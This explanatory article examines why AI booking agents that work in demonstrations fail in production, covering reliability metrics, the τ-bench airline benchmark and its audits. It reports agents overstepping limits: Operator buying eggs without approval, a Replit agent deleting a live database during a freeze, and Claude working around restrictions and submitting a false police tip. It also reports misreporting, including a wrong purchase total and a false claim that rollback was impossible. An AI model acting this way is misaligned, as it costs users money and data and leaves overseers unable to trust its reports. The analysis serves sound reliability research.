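# Why AI agents that work in demonstrations fail in production: faulty systems, changing requests and ambiguous instructions

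## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. An agent can search an airline's schedule, reserve a seat and pay for it, whereas a chatbot answers questions about flights. Developers often introduce an agent with a demonstration, in which it carries out one task from start to finish in front of an audience. Production is the stage after that, when customers make requests the developer did not choose and the systems the agent uses sometimes break. An agent that does well in a demonstration can do much worse in production.

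Flight booking is a useful example because most readers have done it and mistakes cost money. Companies also like to demonstrate it. On 12 November 2026 the travel-technology firm Travelport, with Booked AI, Basis Theory and Mastercard, announced that an agent had bought a real airline ticket, from search to issued ticket. According to a trade report, FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), this was a demonstration, not a public launch. The traveller approved the itinerary and the amount before payment, and the companies disclosed neither the airline nor the price. A run like that shows that the parts can work together, but not how often they do.

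### One booking with nothing going wrong

Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon on 12 March, paid for with the card on file. The model cannot contact an airline by itself, so it writes a tool call, a request to an outside program. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, sends the request and returns the reply. It also supplies the tools and instructions, repeats failed calls and sets the rules for stopping. Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together.

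The booking then takes five steps. The details follow Duffel's *Holding Orders and Paying Later*, the documentation for an interface that lets software book flights.

1. Search: the agent sends the route, the date and the passenger, and receives a list of offers with prices.
2. Hold: the agent creates an order without paying. The airline keeps the seat until a stated deadline. On some offers it also guarantees the price for a time.
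3. Pay: the agent retrieves the order to get the latest price, then sends a payment for that amount.
4. Ticket: the airline issues an electronic ticket, whose number appears in the order.
5. Confirm: the agent retrieves the order once more, checks that it no longer awaits payment and that a ticket exists, and tells the traveller.

The full record of these calls and replies is the run's trajectory. A mistake does more harm at some steps than at others. The agent can search twenty times without harm, and an unpaid hold expires on its own. Payment is a committed action, meaning one that changes the outside world and may be hard or impossible to undo. In *Seeking Value*, Newsweek's coverage of a sponsored series (Mills, 2026), Nambi Palanivelu of the IT company Cognizant says that the AI can recommend, but "the system of record has to commit".

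The fifth step matters because an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation, yet the step looks like a courtesy and is easy to leave out. Anthropic uses this example to show why testers should look past the closing message. Testers can catch the error with an end-state check, which compares the final state of the database with the state that a correct run should leave. In a real airline, that state is spread across several records. Hoyles's presentation for the airline association IATA, *How shopping and paying for travel is changing*, lists separate records for the booking, the ticket, the payment and the seat inventory, all of which have to agree even though the customer sees a single confirmation screen.

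### Four departures from the script

Real bookings depart from this path in four main ways. The most obvious is a system error. If the fare has moved since the agent last looked, Duffel's interface rejects the payment with a "price changed" error, and if the airline has altered the flight, with a "schedule changed" error. Cards can also be declined. In the IATA survey that Hoyles presents, a quarter of passengers reported a recent card decline when buying a ticket, with no AI agent involved. An agent can react to an error message, but a silent failure, such as a search that returns half the flights without a warning, gives it nothing to react to. Testers reproduce both kinds of failure by fault injection, which means making tools fail on purpose.

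The connection may also drop after the agent sends the payment, so that no reply comes back. The airline may have taken the money or may never have received the request, and the agent cannot tell which. Paying again risks a double charge, while giving up risks losing the seat at the deadline. Software engineers' standard protection is an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. It helps only if the scaffold attaches the key and the receiving system honours it.

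The traveller may also change the request: "Sorry, make it the 13th." A message that changes the task while the agent is working is an interruption. Its consequences depend on when it arrives. Before the hold, the agent only has to search again, but after payment, the change may mean a change fee, a refund claim or a second ticket.

Finally, the request may be ambiguous from the start. An underspecified instruction omits a needed detail or allows more than one reasonable reading. Mills gives the example of a trip "within company policy", which doesn't specify whose policy applies or how it restricts the booking. An agent that guesses wrong can complete all five steps without an error message and deliver a valid ticket for the wrong trip.

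A demonstration with a cooperating airline leaves out obstacles that can stop an agent from booking at all. For *Is the airline industry ready for agent led bookings*, Bain & Company tried three kinds of tool on airline and travel-agency websites and counted a booking as successful if the tool merely reached the payment page. None did so reliably. Agents that operate a web browser got stuck on date pickers, sometimes looping for 10 to 20 minutes, and identity checks and session time-outs interrupted bookings. Newer models may cope better with date pickers, but identity checks exist to keep software out, however good the model is. In November 2026 United Airlines banned AI agents from booking for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

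### The best run and every run

Even without any of these departures, an agent may book the flight on Monday and fail on the identical request on Tuesday, because language models choose their words partly at random. One success therefore says little, and testers repeat each task. They summarise the repeats in three ways:

- pass@1 is the average chance that a single run of a task succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds.
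- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test in which a language model plays the customer. They argued that pass@k suits finding a solution, as when a programmer tries many candidate programs and keeps the one that passes its checks, but that customer service requires the same good result each time.

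If every run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Nobody knows p, so testers estimate. They run the task n times and count c successes. C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of the n, and C(c,k) is the number of those picks that contain only successes, so

pass^k ≈ C(c,k) / C(n,k)  and  pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k),

averaged over all tasks in the test. Take an agent that books the Lisbon flight in 7 of 10 runs, and set k at 3. There are C(10,3) = 120 ways to pick three runs, and C(7,3) = 35 of them are all successes, so pass^3 comes to 35/120, or about 29%. Only one pick consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%. The same ten runs support a pass@1 of 70%, and all three numbers are correct. (Cubing 0.7 would give 34%. That shortcut comes out too high on average, which is why Yao and colleagues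 count combinations. Ten runs are still a small sample.)

You can't calculate pass^k from a published pass@1 alone. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and therefore passes three runs in a row about 42% of the time. This holds if the agent has a 75% success rate on each task. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the others also has a pass@1 of 75%, but its pass^3 is 56%. The second agent is better to use because its failures are confined to tasks that its operator can identify and exclude.

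A presenter who rehearses a booking several times and shows the best recording is showing something close to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026) gives the example of a twenty-sided die that must land on one particular number. Its pass@100 is 99.4%, yet it fails on 95% of rolls. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable checker and no person waiting. Flight booking is a poor fit for that exception because the customer cannot discard a failed run in which the agent bought a ticket. A customer who wants the agent to book every trip needs pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

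The gap between the two measures depends on the model. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models five times each on 467 tasks that involve calling business software through its programming interface. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once in five tries ranged only from 85% to 92%, but the share it solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. GPT-5.4-mini's five-out-of-five score was 26 points below its average score on a single run, while the gap for the leading models was 2 to 4 points. The models tested were on sale in July 2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Stronger ones have come out since. For the best models, inconsistency on an identical and clearly stated task is already a fairly small problem, which makes the four departures above matter more.

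### Do small errors multiply?

A popular explanation for failure in production is that errors compound across the steps of a task. Suman Debnath of the computing company Crusoe says in an interview, *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* (Chaney, 2026), that with a 10% error rate per step, a seven-step task succeeds only 48% of the time. With a 95% success rate per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

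The multiplication is right, but it assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently and that the agent never recovers from an error. Suppose instead that the agent always notices when a step has failed and can retry it once, and that the retry is independent of the first attempt. If the error rate per attempt is still 5%, both attempts at a step fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and all ten steps succeed 0.9975^10 of the time, or about 97.5%.

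Most of that gain depends on the agent always noticing when a step fails. If it notices with probability d, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × d × 0.95. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) provides an estimate of d for agents that operate a computer through its screen, in workflows of 60 steps or more. Given their own failing runs without a hint, the best models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) noticed at most 37.7% of the errors and recovered from fewer than a quarter. With d at 0.377, the ten-step success rate drops from 97.5% to about 72%. That is probably too low as a general estimate, because the test used runs that had already gone wrong, and such runs seldom include errors that an agent catches straight away. The same reservation applies to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), in which Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of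 multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Still, both results suggest that the weakness lies in noticing errors, and an agent that doesn't notice an error has no reason to retry.

Retries are not independent of first attempts either. Wang and colleagues cite results for an older coding agent built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that drop. They illustrate the value of recovery with assumed probabilities. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if they can't recover from errors, and about 60% do if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

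Assuming that steps are independent can also underestimate an agent's success. Wan and colleagues tested subtasks singly and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If the steps were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final subtask and the earlier ones that later work depended on. The rest is plausibly due to correlation, since a model that handles the start of a chain tends to handle the remainder. Longer chains did fail more often, but the failure rate rose far less steeply than the popular argument implies.

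*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, made a similar argument in terms of time. It proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of task length, with length measured by how long a person would need. Ord has since withdrawn the idea, because the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns that this apparent fall may only reflect averaging over unlike tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 20%. The average risk starts at 10.5%. After ten steps most of the hard tasks have already failed, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 3%, although the risk for each task has stayed the same.

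### A mixture of requests

Averaging over different kinds of request also explains much of the gap between an agent's performance in a demonstration and in service. Gupta (2025) suggests in *ReliabilityBench* that a booking agent should be judged by the percentage of 1,000 runs that would succeed with varied wording and occasional faults. That percentage depends on which requests customers send. The figures in the following table are invented, and each request is counted under only one kind.

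| Kind of request | Share of requests | Success rate | Successes per 100 requests | Failures per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55% | 95% | 52.25 | 2.75 |
| Meets a system fault or lost connection | 10% | 70% | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| Revised midway | 15% | 55% | 8.25 | 6.75 |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 60% | 12.00 | 8.00 |
| All | 100% | 79.5% | 79.50 | 20.50 |

A demonstration that uses only clean requests accurately shows a 95% success rate on them, but the rate across all customer requests is 79.5%. Clean requests make up more than half the traffic but cause only about an eighth of the failures, so eliminating those failures would raise the overall rate only to 82.25%. Raising success on ambiguous requests from 60% to 80% would bring it to 83.5%, but a demonstration with clean requests would not show that improvement.

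The presenter benefits from choosing both the request and the run. A presenter who tries a clean request three times has a 99.99% chance of at least one good recording, if the runs are independent. A customer who books three trips, each drawn at random from the mixture in the table, has about a 50% chance that all three are booked correctly.

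## Incidents with systems in public use

Journalists, customers and a tribunal have recorded a few individual failures in enough detail to reconstruct them and show how they affected people, which percentages can't do. Most of the accounts come from the people affected, who saw the system's messages and the damage but not every step the system took, so what happened is better established than why.

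### Operator and the eggs

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses its own web browser, as a preview for subscribers paying $200 a month. According to Futurism, the company advertised uses such as booking flights and wrote in its announcement that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order.

The following month the columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave Operator an address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", as he described in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). To search, the agent needed his logins for grocery delivery accounts that had credit cards saved in them. It first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler replied that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator then switched to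 Instacart, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later he got a phone alert about a purchase on his card.

The eggs cost $13.19. Operator had also accepted a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag, bringing the total to $31.43. It reported the purchase only afterwards and gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thought it probably got the total wrong because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

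The request was ambiguous, since "cheapest" could mean the lowest price per dozen or the lowest bill. Reaching Mercato's minimum would have taken four cartons, or $23.96 before any fees, so the agent had some reason to look elsewhere. But neither meaning called for a priority fee or a purchase, and Fowler had asked the agent only to find eggs. His remark about adding eggs, which arrived while the agent was working, may have prompted it to check out, but the column does not establish that. The only certain failure is that Operator did not ask for approval, which would have let Fowler refuse before any money was spent.

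OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests it knew of other cases. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user.

Another of Fowler's tests went wrong but did no harm. Operator looked for a cheaper internet plan and reported one at $13 a month. The page offered a plan for $13 less than the $68 Fowler was paying, but the agent had missed the minus sign. Fowler found the figure suspicious, looked at the browser window and asked for the full price with taxes and fees. Operator then gave the right total and found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. The agent misread a price in both tasks, but only the egg search ended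 in a purchase.

### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted the production database, which held the live data, for an app that Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry. He was using Replit's service for vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

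The agent did this during a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. SaaStr says its instructions to the agent included eleven warnings in capital letters. The failure was therefore not caused by a missing or ambiguous instruction.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked on seeing empty query results. If that is accurate, a silent failure may have triggered the commands, but nobody has established why the results were empty or whether they were wrong. The agent's explanation is also weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action without having access to the real one. The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although the project had taken nine days.

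The agent was also wrong about recovery, an error that could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation had already stated that a rollback covers database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget.

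SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and of trying to conceal the deletion. Masad's explanation suggests instead that the agent made up its statement about recovery because it lacked the relevant information. Either way, the result is the same for a customer deciding whether to give up on the data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statements if he had known what he knew now.

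Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that it should never have been possible. It was possible because Replit apps used a single database for both testing and live customer data, which SaaStr admits it had never imagined. The eleven warnings were only text given to the model and did not block any commands. Replit's main repair was to give each app separate development and production databases and confine the agent to the development one by default, so that the same command would now destroy test records even if the model ignored the warnings. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that this separation began as a beta release and that Lemkin was to receive compensation. Replit's 2026 documentation describes the separation as the normal arrangement.

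Replit also gave the agent access to the internal documentation, introduced a one-click restore and announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making them. SaaStr welcomed these measures but judged them incomplete. Separate databases protect live data from an agent that ignores a freeze, but they don't stop it from changing the code, and SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would.

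Both Operator and Replit's agent had access that their tasks did not require. Fowler's search needed a login, which also gave Operator access to a credit card. Lemkin's agent needed a database to build against, and Replit's design supplied the live one. According to heise online, Lemkin later advised being completely sure what data an agent can touch.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

OpenAI and Replit both acknowledged their agents' failures, but Air Canada disputed that it was responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known precedent for airlines. The chatbot answered questions but, unlike an agent, took no actions, and the customer, Jake Moffatt, bought the tickets. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was, so the decision doesn't establish whether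 it used a language model.

On 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day for C$794.98 and a return flight five days later for C$845.38. An employee had estimated by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether Moffatt could claim it later.

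Moffatt applied for the reduced rate on 17 November, well within the 90 days. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Rivers held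 that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

Air Canada's better argument was that the chatbot had linked to the page with the correct rule. Rivers rejected that as well, because the airline had not explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.

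Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, based on the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The itemised amounts in the decision actually give a difference of C$670.88. Two of its additions are off by C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.)

It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to agents. If an airline's own agent issued the wrong ticket, the airline would have trouble arguing that the software was a separate party, since that argument failed for a chatbot. An agent that the customer uses, such as Operator, raises a different question, because the airline may have made no false statement. The decision also gives customers only limited protection in disputes with airlines. A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind higher courts, and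 Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, without supplying a copy of the relevant part. An airline that supplies its contract might do better.

The evidence doesn't show why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, so the case can't be assigned to any of the four kinds of failure. But an agent that consulted the same chatbot for a traveller would have encountered a silent failure, because the reply was confidently worded and well formed but stated the wrong rule.

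### Where booking agents hand over to the user

Consumer agents still largely follow OpenAI's plan for Operator, in which the software searches and fills in forms and the user takes over at sensitive points. ChatGPT's agent mode, Operator's successor, asks permission before "taking actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase", according to a guide from AARP, the American organisation for older people. The user can interrupt it and take control of the browser at any time. OpenAI also trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

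Operator also handed control to the user at login. It paused when it needed a password and stopped recording while the user typed it into the browser. On highly sensitive sites, such as those of banks, it worked only while the user watched the browser window.

For a flight, this means the agent can compare offers and enter passenger details, while the traveller signs in and, as in Travelport's demonstration, approves the purchase. Some airlines don't allow even that. United, for example, bans agent bookings.

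The handovers take time. Fowler counted Operator's constant pauses among its biggest limitations, and a traveller who has to stay at the screen gains less from an agent. The handovers also protect the traveller only if the approval request is accurate. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve the eggs at $19.68, the total it later reported, Fowler might have agreed and still paid $31.43. Baggage and seat charges that an airline adds at checkout create the same risk. A scaffold that takes the amount directly from the order, as in the Duffel procedure, would be safer than one that relies on the agent's reading of a screen.

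Even an accurate request for approval can fail if the traveller approves it without reading it. A wrong date is easy to miss, and an agent that asks for approval at every small step encourages its user to click yes without checking.

### Why incidents give no failure rate

These cases show how agents can fail but not how often they do, because calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts. OpenAI said that Operator "occasionally" skipped confirmations, but did not say how many purchases Operator had handled. A hundred unauthorised purchases a week could come from a million tasks with one failure in 10,000, or from a thousand tasks with one failure in ten. News coverage could be the same in both cases, although the second agent's failure rate would be a thousand times higher.

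Whether a failure becomes public also depends on who suffers it. Fowler had a newspaper column, and Lemkin ran an industry community. Moffatt was willing to take an airline to a tribunal over less than C$900. A traveller who quietly cancels a wrong booking may leave no public record. *Incident 1028*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the egg purchase, is based on a single report, Fowler's column.

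News coverage also makes failures look more common than they are, because successful tasks are rarely reported. Operator booked a restaurant table for Fowler that same week, but that success drew little attention. None of these incidents involved an agent buying the wrong flight. They show weaknesses that a booking agent could share, but the products date from 2025 and their makers have since changed them.

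### Tests on live websites

A test can supply the missing number of attempts, and the most realistic way to test a web agent is to run it on the live web. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off internet access for all its evaluations until it could be confident of controlling its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

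According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form falsely suggesting that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

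In this case, the evidence points to an underspecified instruction as at least part of the cause. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or sending destructive content. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", in the company's words, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). That gap helps explain why the model submitted a form, but not why it invented a sighting, since few people would need to be told not to make up evidence in a murder case.

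Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely. Booking agents routinely meet restrictions such as identity checks, session time-outs and declined cards. Working around a restriction is a different weakness from failing to notice an error, and better error detection alone would not fix it, because the agent has already noticed the obstacle.

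A more serious incident occurred at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with live internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of about 21%, and no such rate is available for the Operator and Replit incidents, but it comes from one hazardous exercise and can't be applied to shopping or travel. Live internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, but the institute has since stopped allowing it.

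Testing a booking agent on a live airline website poses the same dilemma. The agent encounters the real date pickers, price changes and time-outs that demonstrations leave out, but its mistakes can affect people who never agreed to take part. The airline might hold seats for passengers who don't exist, leaving none for a real traveller. Written prohibitions are a weak protection, as in the cases of Lemkin's instructions in capital letters and Anthropic's list.

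A tester can end the run at the payment page, as Bain did. That prevents unwanted purchases but leaves payment, ticketing and confirmation untested, the steps where mistakes do the most harm. In a simulated airline, the agent can go all the way to a ticket without affecting anyone, and the tester can then check the end state. But a simulation contains only the faults and customers that its builders thought to include.

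## τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk

The best-known simulated airline is part of τ-bench, the test for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k. They built the test at Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. Its name stands for tool, agent and user. Model developers quote τ-bench scores when they release new models, so a fault in the test can mislead anyone choosing an agent. Several research groups have audited it since 2025 and found some faults that lower scores and others that raise them.

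### How the test works

The agent plays an employee at the airline's service desk, and a second language model plays the customer. That model's instructions specify who the customer is, what they want and which compromises they will accept. The agent can't see these instructions, only the customer's messages, and the customer sees the agent's replies but not its tool calls.

The agent also receives the airline's policy, which has rules about payment, baggage, changes, cancellations and compensation. The agent has 13 tools. Six change the database, for instance by booking or cancelling a reservation. The other seven, such as flight search, a calculator and a transfer to a human colleague, do not change it. The database holds 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 reservations. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 115 set in an online shop.

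The tools enforce only part of the policy. Paying with a card that isn't in the customer's profile returns an error, but the cancellation tool doesn't check whether the policy allows the cancellation. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the policy document warns the agent about such gaps twice. The paper adds a gate that enforces the rules in code, and in 100 runs with the model Qwen3-235B no forbidden change got through. Like Replit's separate databases, such a gate works even when the model doesn't follow the written rule.

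The conversation ends when the simulated user sends a stop signal, and the agent may take at most 30 actions. A program then computes the grade:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the answer key produces, and 0 otherwise. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every figure or fact the key requires, such as a refund amount, and 0 otherwise. The agent passes only if both are 1, with no partial credit.

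This end-state check is fast, needs no human judge and accepts any wording, but it works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, then repeatedly ran it with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, read the trajectory and reworded the instruction until they saw no ambiguity.

### One booking from request to grade

In the first airline task, the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May in economy. According to the hidden instruction, Li won't leave before 11 a.m., prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and wants the cheapest flight that fits. Li has three bags, declines insurance and hopes to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline takes only one, Li wants to use the larger and put the rest of the fare on a particular card. The instruction also tells the simulated user to mention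 only what the agent asks about.

Yao and colleagues print a successful run by GPT-4o:

1. The agent asks for Li's user ID and the details of the trip, then looks up the profile. It shows a gold member with two credit cards and certificates worth $250 and $100.
2. A search for direct flights finds two, leaving at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. Li rejects both and only now mentions the 11 a.m. limit.
3. A search for one-stop flights finds four itineraries through Atlanta. The two cheapest leave at 7 a.m. The agent offers the two evening ones, at $255 and $261, and Li takes the first.
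4. The agent lists the details and asks how Li wants to pay. Li asks for both certificates. The policy allows one per reservation, so the agent proposes the $250 certificate and $5 on the card, and Li agrees.
5. The agent calls the booking tool with the flights, the passenger, the two payments, three bags and no baggage fee, since a gold member in economy checks three bags free. Li ends the conversation.

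The new reservation matches the answer key, so the run passes. If the agent had booked the $261 itinerary or charged for one bag, the database would not have matched and the run would have failed, no matter how smoothly the conversation went.

The check misses anything that doesn't affect the database or the required figures. If the agent had booked without asking Li to confirm, it would have broken the policy and still passed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tries to address it on the same tasks by grading separately what the agent did and what it told the customer about the policy.

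Steps that write to the database therefore decide most grades. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, measured how much each kind of step matters. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing write cut the odds of passing by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. Part of this gap comes from the grading rule, because an extra write changes the database that the grader checks and an extra lookup does not. But the rule reflects a real difference, because a booking, unlike a lookup, is a committed action.

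### Scores from 2024 onwards

GPT-4o was the strongest model in the original experiments and passed 35.2% of airline tasks. In a later run on the τ-bench leaderboard, it scored 42.0% at pass^1, but 27.3% at pass^2, 22.0% at pass^3 and 20.0% at pass^4. If GPT-4o's chance of passing had been 42% on every task, pass^4 would have been about 3% (0.42^4). The actual figure of 20.0% means that GPT-4o passed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

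The airline's rules caused much of the difficulty. When Yao and colleagues withheld the policy document, GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Its score on the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%.

Sierra has since released two larger versions. τ²-bench (2025) added a telecom section in which the customer can also use tools. For example, a caller might try to fix a phone while the agent gives directions. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes this as closer to real technical support than the earlier sections, in which only the agent could act. τ²-bench kept the airline tasks, including their faults. τ³-bench added a banking section and spoken conversations, and it corrected many of the older tasks. By April 2026, Sierra's *tau3-bench* (2026) contained 375 tasks in four domains.

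Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, scored 70.1% on the uncorrected airline tasks, compared with GPT-4o's 42.0%. The highest airline score that Anthropic reports for Opus 4.5 is 87.8%, but that was on a corrected version of the test, so it is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's score.

### Faults in the answer key

Cuadron and colleagues estimated that errors in the airline tasks capped the achievable score at roughly 70%, compared with about 92% for the shop tasks. They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions too vague. They rewrote the faulty tasks and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. Princeton University's leaderboard removed tasks instead. Its *τ-bench (airline, original)*, citing the Amazon work, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems, and its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also uses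 those 26 tasks.

In a second audit, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, a similar total. They examined runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones, and used these to write a set of criteria. Two language models applied the criteria to the full logs, and the researchers then checked every task by hand.

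| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key cancels a basic economy booking that meets none of the policy's conditions for cancellation |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 8 | The customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instruction doesn't specify which |
| The database or the grading is wrong | 8 | The key contains a different date of birth from the one the agent's tool returns |

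In the first kind, an agent fails if it follows the written rules and passes if it breaks them. In the second kind, the grade depends partly on luck, because an agent passes when its reading, or the simulated user's, happens to match the answer key. That helps explain how a single run can score as high as 70% even though half the tasks are faulty.

When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, average pass^5 over the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Those tasks make up half of the test, so the original average should be midway between the averages for the sound and the faulty tasks. Average pass^5 on the faulty tasks was therefore about 1.6%, meaning that agents almost never passed one of them five times in a row.

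The rise in the score doesn't by itself prove that the tasks were faulty. Dropping tasks that every agent fails raises the average even if those tasks are merely hard, and the audit began with tasks that nearly every agent failed. The list of individual faults is better evidence, because anyone can check it against the policy and the database. Kirgis and colleagues provide further support, since they finished their own audit before learning of Amazon's. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, judging 20 faulty and 21 sound. Kirgis and colleagues alone rejected five of the other nine, and the Amazon team alone rejected four, so the set of tasks left in a corrected test depends partly on who audits it.

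Correcting the tasks changes how models compare with one another. Anthropic ran three of its models on the τ² airline tasks as published and on its own corrected version:

| Model | Published tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

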